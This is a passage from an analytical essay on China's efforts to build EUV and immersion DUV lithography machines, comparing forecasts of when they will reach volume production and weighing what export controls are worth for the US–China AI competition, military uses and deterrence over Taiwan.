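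China's publicity about its EUV progress calls for some caution. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said China might be trying to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to a domestic motive, since state-funded projects have to show results and need more money to continue.

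An earlier announcement was accurate but misleading. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced a Chinese lithography machine that could draw lines 8 nm wide, far finer than an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine draws each pattern point by point with an electron beam. That works for research and for making masks, but it is far too slow for mass-producing AI chips.

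### Hiring, hacking and used parts

Chinese engineers can try to learn how to build an EUV machine from people who already know, an option ASML didn't have. Starting in 2019, China offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), along with help buying a home. The Shenzhen project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers in particular. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters's sources said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

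ASML can do little to stop former employees from sharing its confidential knowledge in China. European privacy law limits how closely it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, went on working in Beijing with government support.

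The AI Futures Project writes that hackers have also broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and it expects that a determined effort by the Chinese state would overcome ASML's defences. But stolen files are probably worth less than experienced people. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed seven industry experts, who rated skilled staff about as important to Chinese toolmaking as money, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

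Even skilled staff know only part of the machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss, so its former employees may know little about how Zeiss polishes and coats them. This could help explain why the Shenzhen team got its light source working but still has trouble with the optics.

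The project takes components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera over each desk records their work, and they earn a bonus for every successful reassembly. Used parts are useful for building one machine and learning from it, but they are a poor basis for building a hundred because the supply is small and Washington and its allies can try to cut it off.

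In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick was reportedly worried that EUV technology had reached China. According to Liu, some industry observers ridiculed this worry because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane and needs extensive installation and servicing. If Lutnick meant a complete, working machine, ASML's records and the patterning in SMIC's newest chips are evidence that none had reached China.

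The weaker claim that some EUV technology has reached China, as parts and knowledge, is probably true. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it does not rule out parts arriving through other sellers. Reuters had reported six months earlier that Chinese engineers were dismantling EUV components with help from former ASML staff. China would still have to turn those parts and knowledge into a machine before it could print chips with them.

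### The first Chinese immersion scanners

Chinese companies are much further along with immersion DUV than with EUV. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company had begun making immersion scanners and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. It had absorbed teams from SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. The machines were due to go to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, a large foundry.

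ASML makes roughly 130 immersion scanners a year, so five is less than 4 percent of its output. Potkin's source also said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. ASML's best immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008.

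In September the Financial Times reported a higher figure, 12 machines by the end of 2026, but attributed them to Yuliangsheng, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Aishengna has taken over Yuliangsheng's team, so both reports are probably about the same machines, and adding the figures would likely double-count them. SMIC and Huawei were testing the machines on relatively simple chips, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production.

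These machines also reportedly rely on foreign parts, including projection lenses from Zeiss, which says that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays the paper's account of how Huawei has tried to fix such weaknesses by investing in suppliers and getting fabs to try their products. An analyst at Bernstein compared Huawei's role to project management. Until a Chinese company can make good enough lenses, production may depend on how many used ones are for sale. Tom's Hardware adds that late deliveries of Japanese components kept the 2026 plan to about five machines, so making 20 in 2027 looks ambitious.

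SMEE's record is another reason for caution. In 2002 Beijing chose the company to develop DUV scanners, but the most advanced one SMEE sells is a dry machine for 90 nm chips. In 2025 an executive at another Chinese toolmaker described seeing an SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab. China's semiconductor industry association counts 18 percent of Chinese lithography purchases as domestic, but most of those machines are for packaging or older chips. ASML still has 98.7 percent of the world market for immersion scanners, according to the AI Futures Project.

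### A forecast from ASML's own history

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before news of the Aishengna machines. The forecast is for when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, so prototypes don't count. To qualify, immersion DUV machines must be able to make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines must be able to make 5 nm chips or better.

The project uses two methods, both of which add the time that ASML and its customers needed to a Chinese starting point. One starts from the beginning of the whole industry's effort, and the other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model. For EUV, the matching works like this:

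1. The Shenzhen prototype of 2025 resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008.
2. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, which was 12 to 14 years later.
3. Adding 12 to 14 years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

The project matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion DUV prototype to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nm in 2015, eight years after those machines, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018, 11 years after them. Both methods give similar results.

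| Milestone | From the start of the industry's effort | From China's current machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips, in large-scale use | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips, in large-scale use | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on ASML's history alone. One company's history can't show how much development times vary. Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV machines and failed, so a method that uses only ASML's dates leaves out the possibility that China's effort stalls.

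The estimated date also depends on which earlier ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype is compared to. The same calculation gives 2044 if the prototype is closer to ASML's first prototype of 2001 than to its demonstration machines, and 2035 if it is as good as the full prototype of 2010. The project reasonably rejects the 2010 comparison because the Chinese machine relies on foreign parts, but the choice of comparison can move the date by up to nine years.

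Another problem with the immersion DUV forecast is that ASML took until 2015 to sell a 7 nm-capable scanner partly because of demand, as well as the difficulty of the engineering. The chip industry went through several nodes between 2007 and 2018, and nobody needed such a machine much earlier. SMIC needs one now and already knows how to make 7 nm chips on immersion scanners, so Chinese companies could aim directly for a 7 nm-capable machine.

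On the other hand, the Chinese industry hasn't yet moved faster than ASML did. ASML shipped its first DUV scanner in 1991, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, 20 years later. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, and SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's in 2025, 21 years later. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, especially when different Chinese companies built the machines. But if the lag stays at about 20 years, Chinese scanners will reach commercial 7 nm production around 2038, at the late end of the project's range.

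### What could change the pace

The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and lists reasons China could finish sooner. Chinese engineers know which approach works, so they can skip dead ends such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried before tin droplets. They also have the leaked knowledge and parts described above. The third phase of the government's national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its priorities. Chinese suppliers can count on demand for EUV machines, whereas ASML's suppliers had to invest without knowing whether anyone would buy them.

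AI itself might help China build EUV machines sooner. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. The project does not quantify this effect and calls it a large source of uncertainty. AI would presumably do less to speed up work that is slow for physical reasons, such as polishing a mirror or testing whether a light source lasts for months.

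A different way of making EUV light could also change the timeline. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator, which could in theory supply several scanners with plenty of power. The accelerator would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, and the work is still an academic project.

Several things could make China slower than ASML was. Chinese suppliers of optics and lasers mostly grew out of university research, whereas Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were world leaders before work on EUV began. American and allied controls on deposition, etching and measuring machines make it harder for Chinese fabs to test a scanner on advanced chips. SMIC also has less experience making the most advanced chips than TSMC had, so its engineers may be less able to tell a scanner fault from a fault elsewhere in the process.

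Chinese fabs have also avoided domestic scanners whenever they could buy ASML's, so Chinese scanner makers haven't had the factory use they need to improve their machines. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. This may lead them to use more domestic scanners, but they can also meet the quota with Chinese etching and cleaning machines and still buy scanners from ASML, so the rule may help scanner makers less than other toolmakers.

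Most of the advantages on this list help China reach a working prototype. A team can learn what to build from hired engineers, used parts and published research. These sources help less with keeping a machine running for months without stopping, which ASML learned to do from years of failures in its customers' fabs. China could therefore reach a first EUV chip much faster than ASML did and still need about as long as ASML did, ten years or more, to get from there to volume production.

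### What the July news does to the forecast

The AI Futures forecast is about machines that make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production, while Aishengna planned to deliver about five machines for testing. JP Morgan's analysts made the same distinction, writing in a note to clients, quoted by Potkin, that a handful of tools was different from tools that could work reliably over thousands of wafer runs. Some reports presented the Aishengna machines as a refutation of the forecast despite this difference. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews.com, contrasted them with the forecast, which was then "barely a month old".

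The AI Futures Project also took into account that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and it expected the resulting machine to resemble the NXT:1950i. Production has started about a year ahead of that target. If the 2026 machines are as good as the project expected the 2027 ones to be, its forecast range for immersion DUV moves a year earlier, from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

If SMIC were making 7 nm chips in quantity on Chinese scanners by about 2029, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Signs of this would probably appear in stages. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine, with published speed and yield, and for delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027.

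However, Chinese scanners might start adding to the supply of AI chips some years before they meet the project's definition of "large-scale," which may be too high a bar for AI. Ten scanners running at half of ASML's maximum speed could print all the processor dies that Huawei wanted in 2026, even with a yield of only 20 percent. If Aishengna delivers 25 machines by the end of 2027, they could do the same job with each running at less than half the speed of those ten, provided that their overlay was good enough for 7 nm, which is a big condition. But a fab could also use the Chinese scanners for the coarser layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones.

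### How the other forecasts compare

Forecasts of how soon China can build its own lithography machines predict different things, which explains much of the apparent gap of more than a decade between them.

| What would happen | Forecast or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | Government target, in Reuters | 2028 |
| First working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | People close to the project, in Reuters | 2030 |
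| Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | By 2030 |
| Immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | UBS, September 2026 | 2028–2031 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips, in large-scale use | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2032–2038 |
| EUV machines | UBS, September 2026 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips, in large-scale use | AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 2037–2044 |

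Patel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's hardly conflict on EUV, although Patel's sounds much bolder. The project points out that ASML had machines one could call pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. If China has pre-commercial EUV machines in 2030 and takes the same 13 years, it will start commercial production in 2043. The forecasts conflict more on DUV, where a fully Chinese machine by 2030 would require replacing the Zeiss lenses and Japanese components within about four years.

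The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years but thinks EUV is unlikely within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Its analyst François-Xavier Bouvignies wrote that Chinese toolmakers "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML's first immersion scanner dates from that year, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Fourteen years from 2026 is 2040, later than any of the AI Futures dates for DUV. UBS is optimistic about immersion scanners only because it is forecasting when China will make many of them, and those machines may print nothing finer than 28 nm in regular production.

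ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind (Shilov, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). He was estimating the current gap rather than forecasting when China would close it. If the estimate applied to EUV, and Chinese companies progressed at ASML's pace, they would reach 5 nm production between 2030 and 2035, 10 to 15 years after TSMC did in 2020. But he seems to have been talking about chipmaking in general, where SMIC's use of foreign scanners makes China look more advanced than its toolmakers are. Speaking about EUV itself in April 2025, he said only that China would need "many, many years".

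The RAND Forecasting Initiative and the forecasting site Metaculus have also asked forecasters about Chinese lithography. The AI Futures Project considers their results useful but very sensitive to the wording of the questions. Metaculus, for example, asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, but a single prototype might meet that description many years before any fab could rely on such machines. CSET's 2021 survey used even vaguer wording, asking when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry.

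Ahn, the Hanyang University professor, said in April 2026 that China could manage a one-off demonstration of an EUV machine but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*. UBS and the AI Futures Project reach much the same conclusion using different methods, but all three draw on ASML's experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

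Chinese planners seem to have similar expectations for DUV. In early 2026 a group of prominent academics and executives, including the heads of Naura and YMTC, proposed that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment. If China met that target on time, commercial 7 nm production on its own scanners would follow in the early 2030s, at the early end of the AI Futures range. The proposal included no comparable date for EUV.

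## What a delay in Chinese chipmaking is worth

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, fabs won't use Chinese EUV machines on a large scale until the late 2030s. The value of that delay to the United States and its allies depends on how much the lack of good chips sets back Chinese AI, and on whether the setback comes in years that matter.

Jensen Huang thinks China loses very little from a delay, because it can combine more of its older chips. That takes more electricity, but he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Jensen Huang* that China has plenty. He called 7 nm chips "essentially Hopper" and said developers had largely trained today's models on that generation of Nvidia chips.

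### Combining weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of Ascend 910C chips, is an example of this approach. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's computing power, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so its total computing power is nearly twice as high. It also has 3.6 times as much memory.

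The extra electricity is affordable. Huawei's system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, or 2.5 times as much for the same amount of computing. Figures in Cunningham (2026), *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, imply that each Huawei system uses about 550 kilowatts. Matching the computing of one Nvidia rack would then take about 200 kilowatts more than the rack uses, which costs $140,000 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 5 percent of the $2.9 million that a rack's 72 chips would cost at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 for Nvidia's newer B300. Since 2011, China has also added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid.

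Networking is a bigger problem. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Nvidia connects the chips within a rack with copper wire. Huawei's system spans 16 racks and needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar design in 2022 but never put it into production, because so many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

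Larger systems add another difficulty. Huawei's next system joins up to 8,192 chips, but according to Epoch AI, they can't all reach one another at full speed, as chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can. Data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested, so programmers must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

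Weaker chips also cost more per unit of computing. If Epoch's guess at the Ascend 950DT's price is right, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the Ascend. The gap is wider in training because of delays and breakdowns. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips replaces three to five Ascends for answering users with a finished model, but eight to ten for training a frontier model.

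The best evidence for Huang's view comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever having to return to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. But LongCat performs well below the leading models. Cunningham infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. TSMC made the dies in most 910Bs, so the run may be weak evidence of what China can do with its own fabs.

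Cunningham also estimates what it would take to train a model like Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and five days on 50,000 GB300s. The experiments beforehand can use four or more times as much computing as the final run. Cunningham therefore thinks a whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Epoch expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for three to six such projects if nobody used the chips for anything else.

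Huang is therefore right that China can train strong models on weak chips, but his argument fails because Huawei won't make enough chips, and spare electricity can't make up for the shortage. To match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would need about 46 million Ascend 950s, some 30 times as many AI chips as it will make.

### What Chinese companies say they lack

Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Executives at the conference blamed limited computing power and American export controls. American computing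 infrastructure is 10 to 100 times the size of China's.

Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes outages, rationing and price rises at Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot by April. Demand had risen partly because of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and can process hundreds of times as much text as a chatbot. DeepSeek warned customers that capacity for its new V4 model would be limited until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in quantity later in the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

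The most detailed statement comes from leaked minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang said that the largest AI models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, about ten times as many as China's best. He also said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

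DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes. But Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that the company paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests the minutes are broadly genuine. Liang also had a reason to emphasise computing, since investors' money can buy it. According to the translation in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he gave a different explanation when asked about post-training, the later stage that refines a model. He said that the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that time limited this work more than money or chips did. Computing therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the gap.

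### How far behind Chinese models are

Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Liang's private estimate was much longer, perhaps because he was thinking of models that American companies had not yet released.

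Some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a program that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk, who wants wider tool controls, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*. The same article cites a broader comparison in which K3 trailed those two American models but beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had announced in April. By that measure, K3 was about three months behind.

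K3 did worse at hacking. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Later estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models still differ. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance difference at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Both figures can be right, because gaining a few percentage points on a test may take months of work.

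A company with a twentieth of its rivals' computing can stay this close partly because it uses computing more efficiently. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each piece of text. Cunningham estimates that using all of them would have made training take 33 times as much computing. Chinese developers can also follow methods that American companies have already shown to work.

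These gaps are poor evidence about Chinese chipmaking, though, because the leading Chinese developers still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The gaps would probably grow if these developers had to rely on Chinese chips alone. How much the gaps grew would depend on the quality and number of those chips, which the tool controls affect.

Comparisons of the best models also leave out how many copies each country can run. Patel told Huang that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand. DeepSeek has been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to Cunningham, who estimates that they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day with V4 Pro. Demand is 3 to 10 trillion a day. With the smaller V4 Flash, the same chips could process 11 to 17 trillion. DeepSeek can therefore meet its customers' demand, but mostly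 with the weaker model. The chip shortage seems to limit how widely China can use its best AI more than it limits how good that AI is.

### Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese companies can also save computing power through distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Those answers contain the results of expensive experiments and expert labelling, which the developer no longer has to pay for in full. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000.

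Distillation can replace only part of the computing power China lacks. A developer still has to train a capable model before that model can learn much from another model's answers, and it needs just as many chips to run the finished model for customers. Distillation therefore helps most with the quality of China's best models, which is where the chip shortage already hurts China least.

Distillation also can't teach a model what the stronger model won't reveal. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyber exploits. This is plausible because American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so their answers would contain few good examples. The article also reports an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

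American companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious users or by keeping their strongest models private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the crackdown works, those developers will need more computing power to stay as close to American companies as they are now, so a shortage of chips will hurt them more.

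### When very powerful AI arrives

The case for chip controls, as ICLE framed it, assumes that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) challenged that assumption in February. It argues that the 2022 controls rested on the belief that more computing power would keep producing better AI. If that progress led within a few years to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all mental work, even a short delay for China could give the United States a permanent advantage.

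Brookings thinks scaling has "hit a wall" and progress will now come from useful applications. Chinese developers already compete in those, and Brookings cites Zhipu's GLM-5, which it says relies entirely on Chinese chips and codes about as well as American models. On this view, strict chip controls would cost Nvidia and others a huge market for little benefit. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman agree that the choice depends on the pace of AI, and would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable.

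The plateau did not happen. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Two months after the Brookings article, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. By July, Chinese developers were giving away a model better than the one OpenAI had announced in April.

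AI has also begun to speed up its own development. CFR reports that American companies use it to build their next models faster, which may be widening their lead. Liang told investors that he saw no limit to scaling language models and that DeepSeek wanted each model to help build the next. Better coding tools now help improve the models, although Brookings treated those tools as a sign that progress had moved from models to applications.

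Rapid progress doesn't prove that a short lead would become permanent, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier as it moved. But even a temporary lead can be useful. Patel's example was Mythos, which Anthropic first shared with American companies so they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. Seven months is long enough to help with that, if the companies use the time.

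The pace of AI also affects chips and machines differently. A licensed H200 can run a model within weeks, while a fab that got its first EUV machine in 2027 would probably need two years or more to make AI chips in quantity.

| When very powerful AI arrives | Effect of keeping the EUV ban from now on | Effect of limiting chip sales now |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2028 | Small, because new machines would hardly have produced any chips | Large, because imported chips are useful at once |
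| Between about 2029 and the late 2030s | Largest, because the machines would have had years to produce chips | Smaller, because many chips sold now would be obsolete |
| After about 2040 | Small, if China has its own machines by then | Small |

China's AI chips would probably be much better today if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines since 2019, so the first row doesn't mean that the ban has been useless so far. But the benefit so far would remain even if the ban ended tomorrow.

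Someone who expects very powerful AI by 2028 should therefore worry more about chip sales and memory than about the next EUV machine. The case for keeping the EUV ban is strongest for someone who thinks Brookings was too pessimistic about AI but expects the decisive developments in the 2030s, even if they doubt the chip controls.

### If AI helps build the machines

Powerful AI could also shorten the delay. According to the AI Futures Project, better systems could help with code and simulations, run automated laboratories, and learn more from each experiment.

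Suppose China would otherwise need 12 years from 2026 to reach large-scale EUV production, which is the middle of the project's 2037–2039 range. If AI makes half of that work three times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, which is slow physical work, the total falls to eight years and China gets there in 2034. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the physical work would take until 2032.

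AI help for Chinese toolmakers weakens the ban most if AI progresses quickly, which is also when computing is most valuable. But running many AI engineers takes a lot of computing, so a chip shortage would limit that help. The effect could still be large, since the Chinese government could give toolmaking priority over chatbots.

### Military uses

A shortage of AI chips restricts some military uses much more than others. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle after losing its radio link runs a small model on a single chip, which must be light and use little power. The same is true of many guidance systems. China already makes millions of phone processors that can handle this kind of work, and simpler systems can use older chips. Training these small models also takes far less computing than training a leading chatbot.

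Even a ban on all immersion scanners, or McGuire's wider ban on tools for 300 mm wafers, would barely reduce the supply of such chips for years, because Chinese fabs already have the machines to make them.

Large clusters matter for work that a military wants to do in large quantities. Searching software for vulnerabilities is the clearest case, because each additional copy of a model can examine different code. Analysing intercepted messages or satellite images is similar. Smith writes that an American lead in hacking could help balance China's superiority in manufacturing weapons such as drones. He finds this argument coherent but says it depends on many assumptions. K3's poor hacking results suggest that the United States had such a lead in July 2026, though the testers examined a public model rather than whatever the Chinese military uses.

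Beijing can also give its armed forces priority for chips. A cluster the size of Meituan's, with about 50,000 chips, would use only 3 percent of Huawei's output for 2026. Tool controls therefore can't keep the Chinese military from having a large cluster, but they can limit how many it has, and they make each one take a larger share of the chips that the rest of the economy could use.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), host Jordan Schneider called it an open question whether advanced chips and AI would reshape the military balance. That uncertainty makes military use a weaker reason for the tool controls than the broader competition in AI, where the shortage of computing power is well documented.

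### Whether the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely

Thompson wants China to keep depending on Taiwan's chips so that an attack, which would probably stop TSMC's production, would hurt China as well as the United States. If Washington cuts China off from those chips, China has less to lose from a war and might even gain, because the United States would lose chips that China couldn't buy anyway.

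This argument counts against chip controls, including the rules that keep TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips, so selling H200s to China makes China more dependent on Taiwan too. The EUV ban on its own does not face this objection, because EUV machines would help China replace TSMC.

Strict controls on both AI chips and EUV machines should most worry anyone who thinks China's reliance on Taiwanese chips deters war. China would have neither TSMC's best chips nor the machines to make its own, so it would have the least to lose from a war that stopped production in Taiwan. A supporter of the EUV ban who accepts this argument therefore has a reason to favour some chip sales.

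Schneider doubts that chips would much influence a decision to go to war. He thinks a Chinese leader would care far more about politics in Beijing and Taipei, the competence of the Chinese military, and whether the United States and Japan would fight. He ranks access to AI hardware about twelfth. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said he accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

Heim also pointed out that in August 2025 almost every Chinese company other than Huawei could still have TSMC make its chips, as long as they weren't AI chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, added that most of the advanced chips China bought from Taiwan and its suppliers were for phones and computers. An attack on Taiwan would put all of those chips at risk, so the chip controls leave in place much of the deterrent that Thompson wants to preserve.

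Miller doubted that Xi Jinping saw AI chips as decisive, because SMIC was still using much of its scarce 7 nm capacity for phone processors. That was a fair inference in 2025, but it will become less reliable as AI grows more important. More powerful AI would also strengthen the arguments both for and against restrictions, because the United States would gain more by denying China chips and China would have more reason to resent losing them.

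A lead in chips might also deter an attack. Schneider suggested that if advanced AI gave American and Taiwanese forces a clear military advantage, a Chinese leader might conclude that there was no chance of winning. This would be a reason for both chip and tool controls, but its strength depends on how much AI matters in battle, which is still unsettled.

Seizing Taiwan's fabs would gain China little, since ASML would presumably stop servicing their EUV machines after an invasion. China would gain lasting control of advanced chipmaking only if it could maintain or replace the machines itself, and the EUV ban delays its ability to do so.
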